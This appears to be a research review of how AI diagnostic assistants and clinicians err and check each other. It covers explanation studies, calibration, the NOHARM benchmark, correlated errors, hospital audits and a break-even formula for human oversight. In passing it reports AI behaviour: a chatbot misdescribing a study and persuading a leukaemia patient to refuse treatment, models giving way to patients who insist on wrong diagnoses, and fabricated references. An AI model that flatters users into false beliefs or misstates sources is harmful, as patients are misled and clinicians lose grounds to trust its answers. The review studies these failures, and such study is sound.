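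The most prominent recent study of AI explanations appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Its preprint, Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), describes an experiment in which 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Some physicians saw only its diagnosis and a confidence figure. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

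Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI gave only a diagnosis and confidence figure, and 17.7 points with the written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that explanations did not make the physicians more accurate.

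Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, since their accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong. In a separate experiment, members of the public telling melanomas from harmless moles lost 21.1 points when a written explanation accompanied a wrong answer. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician could also replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis and get the same score.

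The study's measure of deference has a similar flaw. It counts physicians as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. Each physician saw two or three wrong AI answers. If those cases were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would have had about a 74% chance of getting all of them wrong (0.885 to the power of 2.5) and being counted as deferential. Medical students relied more on the AI in the same task, which is better evidence that experience protects against deference, though it does not show how much it protected the physicians.

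The researchers also varied whether physicians saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Among those who received written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. With 153 physicians divided among eight groups, that is a difference of three or four people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a weak point in physicians' defences. The published abstract, listed by Stanford University, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The order made no clear difference to the accuracy of the physicians' final answers.

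Written explanations seemed to improve calibration. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the explanations. Xu and colleagues think that physicians' caution about language models made them think harder. The first correlation may also have been low because nearly all of the first-round diagnoses were wrong, so accuracy varied little.

Less experienced users had the opposite result in a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues, described in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 111 pre-clinical medical students answered 25 multiple-choice vignettes. One group worked alone, one had correct AI explanations and one had plausible but misleading ones. Correct explanations did not improve accuracy, and students given misleading ones were less accurate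 than those working alone. The misled students also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Because this trial had a group without AI, it could show that the misleading explanations did harm, which the trial in Pakistan could not.

Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence without clearly improving their accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics became significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate, with an AI that showed its reasoning. Junior clinicians' confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5, and senior clinicians' from 3.5 to 3.7. The study was too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, so some of the added confidence may have been justified.

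*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately, though the participants were not clinicians. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading an explanation. The explanation did make them more confident. Hospitals should therefore not treat clinicians' confidence in an assistant's explanations as evidence that the explanations improve accuracy.

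AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study of chest imaging by Song and colleagues. It found that high model confidence was associated with correct decisions. Good explanations encouraged readers to accept right answers but could also make them rely on wrong ones. Expertise seemed to offer some protection, so radiologists may be better placed to judge a model's answers. The study of CORA's citations found much the same pattern.

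### Learning from an AI's record

If explanations and stated confidence are unreliable guides, clinicians might learn from experience when to trust an assistant. The main obstacle is how slowly that experience builds up. Suppose a clinician sees 20 AI answers a day, 5% of them are wrong, and the clinician learns the outcome of one case in ten. The number of known errors per day is

20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1,

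or one every ten working days. After 100 working days, about five months, the clinician will know of ten errors among 200 outcomes. The true error rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

That is still only an overall rate. To learn which answers to doubt, the clinician needs to know how well the assistant does on particular kinds of question. If the questions are spread evenly over ten subjects, the clinician will learn of one error in each subject every 100 working days. A more accurate assistant makes its weak subjects harder to identify because there are fewer errors to learn from. At an error rate of 1%, the clinician would learn of one error every 50 working days across all subjects.

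Clinicians do not see a random sample of outcomes. If patients come back mainly when treatment fails, a clinician might learn the outcome of half of the assistant's wrong answers but only 8% of its right ones. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would then seem wrong in about a quarter of the cases with known outcomes. If patients with missed diagnoses go elsewhere instead, the same assistant could seem almost perfect.

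Developers may also replace the model before the clinician has learned much about it. In September 2025, the best model got about 30% of cases right on the first version of RadLE. By 20 November, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a new model had reached 51%, ahead of trainee radiologists at 45%. Calibration can change as quickly. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test, calibration error fell from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. A clinician who had learned to discount the older model's confidence might discount the newer one's too much.

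A hospital can learn much faster than any of its clinicians. If 200 clinicians each see 20 answers a day, with the same error rate and the same share of known outcomes, their combined record gains 20 known errors a day. One clinician would need 200 working days to see as many. The hospital could also test each new version of the model on stored cases with established diagnoses before anyone uses it. Someone would have to confirm those diagnoses and remove details that the clinicians learned only later. The stored cases should also include patients who seemed to do well, because a collection of only known failures would distort the error rate.

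The hospital would then have to decide what to show its clinicians. Kuhn's experiment suggests that showing them one mistake after another could make them doubt the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. Leaving them to work out the pattern from individual patients would be no better, since the physicians in the Spanish drug experiment saw 60 outcomes and still believed in a meaningless label. A summary of similar cases would be more useful, such as "This version was right in 72 of 80 similar cases where it stated at least 95% confidence". Clinicians could then treat a stated confidence of 95% or more as about 90% for this kind of case.

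Adjusting a model's stated confidence to match its measured accuracy does not make it easier to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If a model states 95% confidence in nearly every answer and is right 90% of the time, the hospital can tell clinicians to expect about one wrong answer in ten, but they will need some other way to identify the wrong answers.

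## How AI errors differ from human diagnostic errors

The causes of an AI assistant's mistakes partly determine how well the methods for catching human diagnostic errors work on them. It also matters whether clinicians tend to go wrong in the same cases.

### What causes the errors

Many human errors depend on the state of the clinician. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians that linked burnout and fatigue to self-reported major errors, and research showing that clinicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. An interruption can also make a physician forget a question they meant to ask. A language model does not tire, and the previous patient cannot influence its next answer unless both are in the same conversation. However, a physician at the end of a night shift may be less likely to notice the model's errors.

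Models also have other weaknesses, and the best known is fabrication. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. A reference to a study that doesn't exist can be a likely continuation, and nothing in that process checks whether the study is real. Products that first retrieve real articles reduce this problem, but the model can still misdescribe an article. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. The AI had misdescribed a study, and two of the study's authors contradicted the AI when Riley's son asked them. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

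A related weakness is agreeing with a user's false belief. Manoranjan and colleagues had nine models diagnose 1,391 written cases. Another AI then played the patient and insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding new symptoms. On average, the models put the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the correct one, the average rose to 32.1%, but the rate was only 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemma-3-27B, an open model, accepted an invented disease in half of its conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

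In another 19.5% of conversations, the models switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. A simulated patient who only expressed doubt caused more switching than most who named a disease. A physician who tests an assistant by asking "Are you sure?" therefore learns little if the answer changes, because the question alone can change it. Some switches may have been improvements, since many cases were hard and the first diagnosis was sometimes wrong. Doctors also give in to insistent patients, and the experiment had no doctors for comparison.

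The order of the findings also matters. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 cases to nine open models one finding at a time, letting the model give a diagnosis or wait for more after each one. Changing only the order of the findings changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. These figures include cases where a model gave a diagnosis with one order and never answered with the other. When a model waited long enough to see the decisive finding in both orders, it gave the possible diagnoses nearly the same probabilities each time. The order therefore seems to have affected when and whether the models answered more than how they interpreted the evidence.

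It can be reasonable for an AI's diagnosis to depend on the order in which it receives the facts. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), reversing the order of a set of facts reduced the share of correct interim diagnoses from 70.3% to 44.3%. But the original order came from a selection made with hindsight, which probably put the most telling facts first, and a doctor would also reach the diagnosis sooner that way. Sensitivity to wording is harder to excuse, because rephrasing leaves the evidence the same. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier research in which rephrasing changed the performance of clinical models by 8% to 50%.

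A model can give different answers to the same question. Even when the randomness in its word choice is turned off, tiny rounding differences can change the output, depending on how many requests the computer is processing at once. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test of 14 commercial services, which received identical requests with randomness set to zero wherever the service allowed it. The services did not reproduce their own assessments, although they were assessing documents about blood glucose meters, not patients.

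Two physicians could describe the same patient to an AI assistant in the same words, get different advice and never find out. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues ran two small open models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. With the larger model at an ordinary level of randomness, the orders for tests, drugs or referrals differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it placed any. In 26 of those tasks, some runs contained no order at all. These models are far weaker than the best ones, so the rates do not apply to the best models. Doctorina, a commercial product, was more consistent. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues ran it twice on 150 simulated patients, and its first diagnosis was either right both times or wrong both times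 in 128 of them (85.3%).

### Anchoring in people and in models

Clinicians and models both anchor, but the causes may differ, so a remedy that helps one may not help the other.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six models on emergency triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care. The models read conversations between a nurse and a patient, most of them written by AI from real hospital records, and rated the urgency at five points along the way. The researchers measured agreement with the correct rating on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record. They scored lower at every point in the conversation, and reading more of it did not help. On 50 conversations where the reader could choose when to decide, the best model scored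 0.295, while three emergency clinicians, who tended to wait longer before deciding, scored between 0.89 and 0.94.

Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient explains why they came, changed the models' performance throughout the conversation, while removing later parts made almost no difference. Yet two of the models could list the danger signs in those later parts when asked, so they could find the evidence but did not use it properly. The four models whose probabilities could be measured assigned a lower probability to the correct rating as they received more of the conversation.

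This differs from human anchoring, in which a clinician's first impression affects what they notice and ask next. The models asked no questions, so this could not have happened to them. When the researchers moved the opening exchange to the end, the models' performance returned to its usual level once they reached it. The models therefore seem to have relied on the patient's complaint wherever it appeared, although position had some effect, since shuffling the conversation also changed their scores. Srirag and colleagues do not explain why the models failed to use the later evidence.

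In *CLIMB* (2026), GPT-5.6 showed a similar failure with patients who had two diseases. It found the disease whose symptoms opened the consultation about twice as often as the other one, although the two were equally severe and it had been instructed not to stop at one. A physician might miss the second disease by ending the search too soon. *CLIMB* proposes that the model may instead treat the diseases as competing explanations, so that evidence for one counts against the other. If so, asking about each disease separately might work better than telling the model to keep looking.

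Premature closure has a similar complication. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the models had much of the necessary knowledge but often answered before they had the evidence. Those still waiting when the decisive finding arrived gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%. The smallest model answered too early in 99.1% of cases. When the researchers turned on the reasoning mode of seven models, which works through a case before responding, all seven answered too early in at least 94% of cases. On the attention view, more deliberate thinking should prevent premature closure in people, but it made the problem worse in these models.

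Some kinds of evidence, such as laboratory results, seem to prompt AI models to answer early. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models answered immediately 75.0% of the time when laboratory results came early, and 13.9% of the time when the same results came later. Feng and colleagues found that, in cases where a model had answered too soon, preventing it from answering until the decisive finding arrived raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points. In the experiment, three other AI models had marked the decisive finding beforehand. A clinic could not copy this rule exactly, because nobody knows in advance which finding will be decisive.

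### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark to measure how much harm an assistant's advice could do if a clinician followed it exactly. It contains 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and ten altered versions of each case. Across the 100 cases, the team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9.

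Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Leaving out or recommending an action rated in between is not counted as either. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged that it could do severe harm. An AI grader compares each answer with the list of rated actions. In a check on 1,410 ratings, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

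Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error. Clinical products that retrieve medical literature had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Wu and colleagues altered the cases to test whether irrelevant details affect the models' advice. Specialists chose changes that should not have affected the recommendations, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse, although the clinical products' scores fell less than those of the general models. The irrelevant details may not explain the whole decline, because the study tracked each model's worst score across the versions of a case. That score can only stay the same or fall as versions are added, and ordinary variation between runs would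 also lower it.

The harm figures do not show how often patients come to harm, because the cases were ones that had puzzled a primary care physician enough to ask a specialist, and a physician would reject some of the bad advice. The grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a physician might not expect the assistant to cover. Asking for a complete plan improved the general models' scores, so some omissions depend on how the user phrases the request. Still, the ranking of the systems hardly changed when the team excluded any one category of action.

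### Why omissions are hard to notice

In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion, and her physician asks whether she can continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and contacting her oncologist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the drug again, more slowly and with medicines to reduce the reaction. A physician who doubts that advice can check it against the guidance on severe reactions, because the questionable recommendation is stated in the response.

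When an AI assistant leaves something out, the physician has no statement to check. If its plan for the woman with the clot in her lung lacks a scan, the physician will notice only by thinking of embolism without a cue. Recalling something absent is usually harder than recognising a mistake on the page, and a physician who consulted the assistant because the subject was unfamiliar may not know what is missing.

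A long answer can make an omission harder to notice. An answer with ten correct recommendations looks thorough, and a clinician who checks all ten may feel the review is complete. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one. A list that omitted the correct diagnosis made the Berlin students more confident but no more accurate.

Running the same request several times can expose some omissions. In 26 tasks, the small model ordered something in some runs and nothing in others, and a program could have flagged the difference. The program could not have determined which runs were right, because in some tasks the correct decision was to order nothing.

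### Whether clinicians and models fail on the same cases

A clinician and an AI would be good checks on each other if the different causes of their errors led them to err on different patients. In software, versions of the same program can fail together even when separate teams write them. Engineers once expected such versions to fail independently, so that one could cover for another. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson put 27 versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

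Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why this happens. Some inputs are harder than others, and even programs with different designs tend to fail on the hard ones. The same arithmetic applies to diagnosis. Imagine that half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and that a clinician and a model each get 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones wrong. Each has an overall error rate of 10%, so independence predicts that both will be wrong in 1% of cases. The actual figure is

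(0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 0.0164,

or about 1.6%. The overlap is 64% larger than predicted, although neither influenced the other and their errors are independent within each group of cases.

In the vignettes used by Zöller and colleagues, cases that were harder for physicians were also harder for the models. The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of all cases, in 49% to 69% of those that an individual physician had missed, and in 68% to 83% of those where the pooled lists of five physicians did not include it. A model still listed the right diagnosis in roughly a third to a half of the cases that one physician missed, which is a large benefit from a second opinion.

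Newer models show a similar overlap. Nkansah and colleagues compared Doctorina, which their company makes, with four leading models and eight physicians. All five AI systems gave the wrong first diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. The physicians were wrong in 43% of cases overall, so if their errors were unrelated to the AI systems' errors, at most three such cases would be expected. This comparison is rough because it rests on only eight cases. The cases were also invented, and when everyone misses one, the official answer may be wrong. Anyone counting shared errors should therefore have a specialist recheck those cases.

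Mammography provides evidence from another kind of AI. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two image-reading programs on cancers from an Australian screening programme. Two radiologists had called each woman's previous mammogram normal, but a panel re-examined those images and judged that the radiologists had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of cases. The better program detected 83% of the missed cancers and about 90% of the others. Both programs also did worse on cancers that two experts had marked in different places.

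These results suggest that cancers that are hard for radiologists to detect are also somewhat harder than others for AI. They give weaker support to the researchers' conclusion that adding AI could catch over 82% of the cancers that two radiologists miss, because the programs were probably reading the later images, on which radiologists had also found the cancer. The programs detected nearly 90% of the cancers that had been invisible on the earlier mammogram.

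### Measuring the overlap in one hospital

The amount of overlap probably differs between hospitals, because their patients and clinicians differ. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital carry out a paired audit before adopting an assistant. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan without AI, and the hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information. Reviewers then score both answers against a standard set in advance.

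Their worked example is hypothetical. A hospital audits 1,000 cases, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 95 cases (9.5%) and the model in 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071,

or 0.71% of cases, which is about seven. The assumed number is 15 (1.5%), or 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues conclude that this hospital cannot count on independent errors.

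The model can still be useful despite its ratio of 2.1, because it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians got wrong. With independent errors it would have been right in about 88, so the overlap removes eight possible corrections per 1,000 cases. A much worse model could have a better ratio. A model that was wrong in half of all cases, independently of the clinicians, would have a ratio of exactly 1 but share about 48 errors with them. A hospital therefore has to look at the model's accuracy as well as the overlap, and Amoei and colleagues require an acceptable result on both. They also want a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

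The main practical problem is that an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence, a limit of 0.86% of cases in their example. A hospital with 1,000 cases could be reasonably sure that the true rate is below this limit only if it found no more than two shared errors, but chance alone would produce about seven. They calculate that even a clinician and model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of this size and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases.

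Few hospitals could review 20,000 cases. At 15 minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours of expert time, and the developer might replace the model before the reviewers finished. A smaller audit would include few cases of rare harm. If 1% of cases involve serious harm, an audit of 1,000 will contain about ten, enough to notice a problem but too few to measure accurately how often it occurs.

A simpler first step would be to run the model on misdiagnoses that the hospital has already confirmed, using only the information available at the time. If the model got 84 of 100 right, its true success rate on such cases would probably be between 76% and 90%. The hospital would also need to run it on a sample of cases that clinicians got right, to see how often the model got those wrong. Confirmed misdiagnoses are not typical of all misdiagnoses, since something led to their discovery, but they would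 give some idea of what the assistant could catch. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a full paired count.

### Differences that affect oversight

A colleague who is unsure may hesitate or suggest asking a cardiologist, though these signals are imperfect. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, and its stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy. Amoei and colleagues note that an invented reference reads much like a real one. Reviewers therefore have to check the answer's content rather than rely on its tone.

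AI errors can also repeat on a much larger scale than human errors. A physician who wrongly believes that pulmonary embolism always causes chest pain endangers their own patients and perhaps those of the residents they teach. A popular assistant can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. If one in 10,000 of the 37 million diagnostic questions sent to OpenEvidence led to the same wrong answer, that answer would be given 3,700 times. Each hospital might see it only once or twice and treat those cases as isolated errors.

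Repeated errors can also weaken second opinions, because a physician who is unsure of the assistant's answer might call a colleague elsewhere who has asked the same assistant. Switching products may not solve this, since the six triage models agreed with each other more than with the correct ratings. But once someone identifies a repeated error, the developer may be able to correct it for every user at once, while retraining thousands of physicians takes years.

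An update can change a model's strengths and weaknesses overnight, whereas a physician's usually change slowly. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can become more accurate on average and still work less well with clinicians. In their hypothetical hospital, a new version might be wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases instead of 75, but share 25 errors with the clinicians instead of 15. Even if the hospital settled every disagreement correctly, it would miss ten more errors per 1,000 cases than before. They recommend a new audit after any major update, which makes the shortage of cases worse.

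The assistant also has no direct access to the patient. Systems such as Doctorina can interview patients, but if they ask whether a leg is swollen, they depend on the answer. A physician can look at both legs and press on the calf. A paired audit that gives the clinician and the model the same written notes removes this advantage, so it may overestimate how many errors the two share in practice. Like a vignette study, it would also miss errors that occur when physicians overlook signs at the bedside.

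### Where the analogy holds

Human and AI errors are most alike when they stem from the case rather than the diagnostician. Unusual forms of a disease are hard to recognize for physicians and models alike if they have learned from typical ones. If nobody records a patient's swollen calf, a rested physician and an excellent model can both mistake a pulmonary embolism for pneumonia.

The errors can also look alike despite having different causes. Most of the serious human errors that researchers count are omissions, in the form of missed or late diagnoses, and so are most of the severe errors on NOHARM. Misleading evidence can affect both AI and doctors. When Feng and colleagues added a strong false clue early in a case, AI accuracy was up to 27 percentage points lower than with a weak one, and some of the effect remained after all the real evidence had arrived. The residents in Brazil and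 the Netherlands, whom researchers had primed with one disease, likewise diagnosed it in patients who had something else.

Physicians adopt wrong suggestions from an AI, and an AI that has seen a physician's diagnoses tends to repeat them. Models may also pick up human habits of thought from training text in which doctors explain their reasoning. If textbooks and case reports describe pulmonary embolism mainly in patients with sudden chest pain, students and models could both learn to overlook it in patients without chest pain.

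## Whether a clinician's check improves on AI alone

If a clinician and an AI assistant tend to fail on the same cases, the clinician will correct few of the AI's errors but can still replace its right answers with wrong ones. Patients do better with the check than with the AI alone if the corrections prevent more harm than the wrong changes cause, which depends on how often each happens and how serious the errors are.

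### How much room an accurate AI leaves

Rearranging the inequality behind the autonomy view gives a break-even formula. With e, c and w again standing for the AI's error rate, the share of its errors that the clinician corrects and the share of its right answers that the clinician spoils, the check improves accuracy only if

w < c × e / (1 − e).

| AI's error rate (e) | Limit on w if c is 40% | Limit on w if c is 80% |
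|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A clinician who changes one right answer in 50 to a wrong one can still improve on an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same clinician makes the results worse, even after becoming twice as good at catching errors. As AI improves, clinicians therefore have to get better at leaving right answers alone if their checks are to keep helping.

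A physician who reads the AI's correct diagnosis but keeps their own wrong one, without meaning to overrule the AI, has the same effect on w as one who deliberately rejects the correct diagnosis.

### Weighting errors by harm

The formula so far counts every mistake equally. To include harm, let H be the average harm of the errors the clinician corrects and h the average harm of the errors the clinician introduces. The check reduces total harm only if

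w < (H / h) × c × e / (1 − e).

In scoring the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time and a clinician corrects 40% of its errors. If the errors the clinician corrects and the ones they introduce are equally harmful, the check reduces harm overall as long as the clinician changes less than 0.8% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones (w). That limit rises to 2.4% if the corrected errors are severe and the new ones moderate (H / h = 3), and to almost 20% if the new ones are only mild. If the corrected errors are mild and the new ones severe, the limit falls to about one right answer in 3,000.

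These weights can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether a check helps, and they are partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose them because they kept the ranking of AI systems stable, not because measurements showed that a severe error is 24 times worse than a mild one. It is also far from certain that clinicians are best at catching the dangerous errors. Most of the severe errors on NOHARM were omissions, and a reviewer could correct a slightly wrong dose but miss the more harmful failure to order a scan.

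### Physicians with and without AI in the NOHARM study

Doubts about the value of a physician's check grew after a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, and physicians using it had 76%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. GPT-4 is long out of date, and Wu and colleagues have since run a larger study with a much stronger model.

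Researchers asked 101 American generalist physicians to write management plans for six NOHARM cases each. For two cases, the physicians could use the internet and standard references but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use any tool they liked. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between physicians affect the comparison less. The researchers scored the 606 plans the same way they scored the AI systems' answers.

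Physicians' plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI. The difference was larger between physicians who used AI and those who did not, but that comparison was not randomised, and physicians may have chosen to use AI for certain kinds of case. Even with AI, physicians scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

The transcripts suggest why. In the 222 cases where physicians exchanged messages with GPT-5.4, it often made appropriate recommendations that they left out of their plans. Sending more messages made no clear difference to the score. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the assistant's answers. So the physicians contributed something the assistant had missed, but they lost more by leaving out its appropriate recommendations.

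Part of the gap may come from how the study scored the plans. Eight language models drafted the list of possible actions that specialists then rated, so the list may favour actions a language model would recommend. The AI grader was also strict about actions that a plan only implied, which penalises anyone who writes briefly. A busy physician might write "treat and review in two days" and expect to explain the warning signs in person. Physicians may also have less to learn from AI in an ordinary clinic than on these difficult cases.

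### What the meta-analyses compared

Emanuel and colleagues rely heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

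The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was about 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's answers, still below the AI. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

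Most of those experiments predate chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less data. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but their results agree with their earlier work, which covered almost entirely different studies, so a large error is less likely.

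Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two partners is a demanding test. Researchers identify the better partner after seeing the results, and when the two are nearly equal, luck helps decide which one scores higher. This makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, but the effect is too small to explain the losses in experiments where the AI was clearly better.

The evidence from clinical settings points the same way but is thinner. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies, and mainly compared clinicians using language models with clinicians working alone. The two studies that measured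 diagnostic accuracy together suggested that clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost useless.

Two others used combined scores for diagnosis and management, which rose by 4.9 points with AI, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In the few studies that also tested AI alone, adding a clinician did not always help. This meta-analysis therefore gives no reliable estimate of what a clinician adds to an AI.

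Some of the losses may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, humans and AI together did about as well as the better of the two alone, or slightly better (0.12), while without feedback they tended to do worse (−0.17). The difference is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Clinicians seldom get prompt feedback at work, so the experiments without it may be closer to ordinary practice.

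### The break-even formula applied to two studies

The randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* gives enough detail to estimate all three quantities in the formula. Eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7% and cut the median reading time from 95 seconds to 76. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points in accuracy and senior ones gained 4.4.

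In 32 of the 5,264 readings with AI (0.6%), a pathologist who had been right without AI was wrong with it. In 477 readings (9.1%), the reverse happened. This is strong evidence that the AI helped the pathologists. But the 0.6% comes from comparing pathologists using AI with the same pathologists working alone, so it does not measure how much accuracy was lost by letting them, rather than the AI, make the final decision.

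The AI was wrong in 120 readings, so by itself it would have been right 97.7% of the time, six percentage points more often than the pathologists who used it. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 readings, so c was about 22%. They were also wrong in about 7% of the readings where the AI was right, and that rate could have been no higher than 0.5% for them to do as well as the AI alone.

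The study of CORA, the assistant that answered questions about skin disease, allows a similar calculation. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply these figures:

| | Lung pathology | Skin disease |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 83.2% right | 70.8% right |
| Clinicians with AI | 91.7% right | 82.6% right |
| AI alone | 97.7% right | 87.5% right |
| AI errors corrected (c) | 22% | 34% |
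| Right AI answers lost (w) | 7% | 10% |
| Limit on w | 0.5% | 4.8% |

In both studies, clinicians improved with AI but would have improved more by copying its answers. The shortfall came mainly from clinicians keeping their own wrong answers after seeing a right one, as many decision-makers did in the tie-breaker simulations, rather than from talking themselves out of good advice.

The pathologists were limited in what they could correct because they often got the same cases wrong themselves. In 81 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologist had already given a wrong diagnosis without AI and then agreed with the AI's wrong one. More vigilance probably would not have helped those patients much.

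These results do not show that the lung AI could work alone in a hospital. The trial covered four tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there. In a separate study of consecutive patients, the same AI had the harder task of predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. A hospital would make a serious mistake if it removed the pathologist from the lymph node task because of the trial results.

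### Studies with real patients

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

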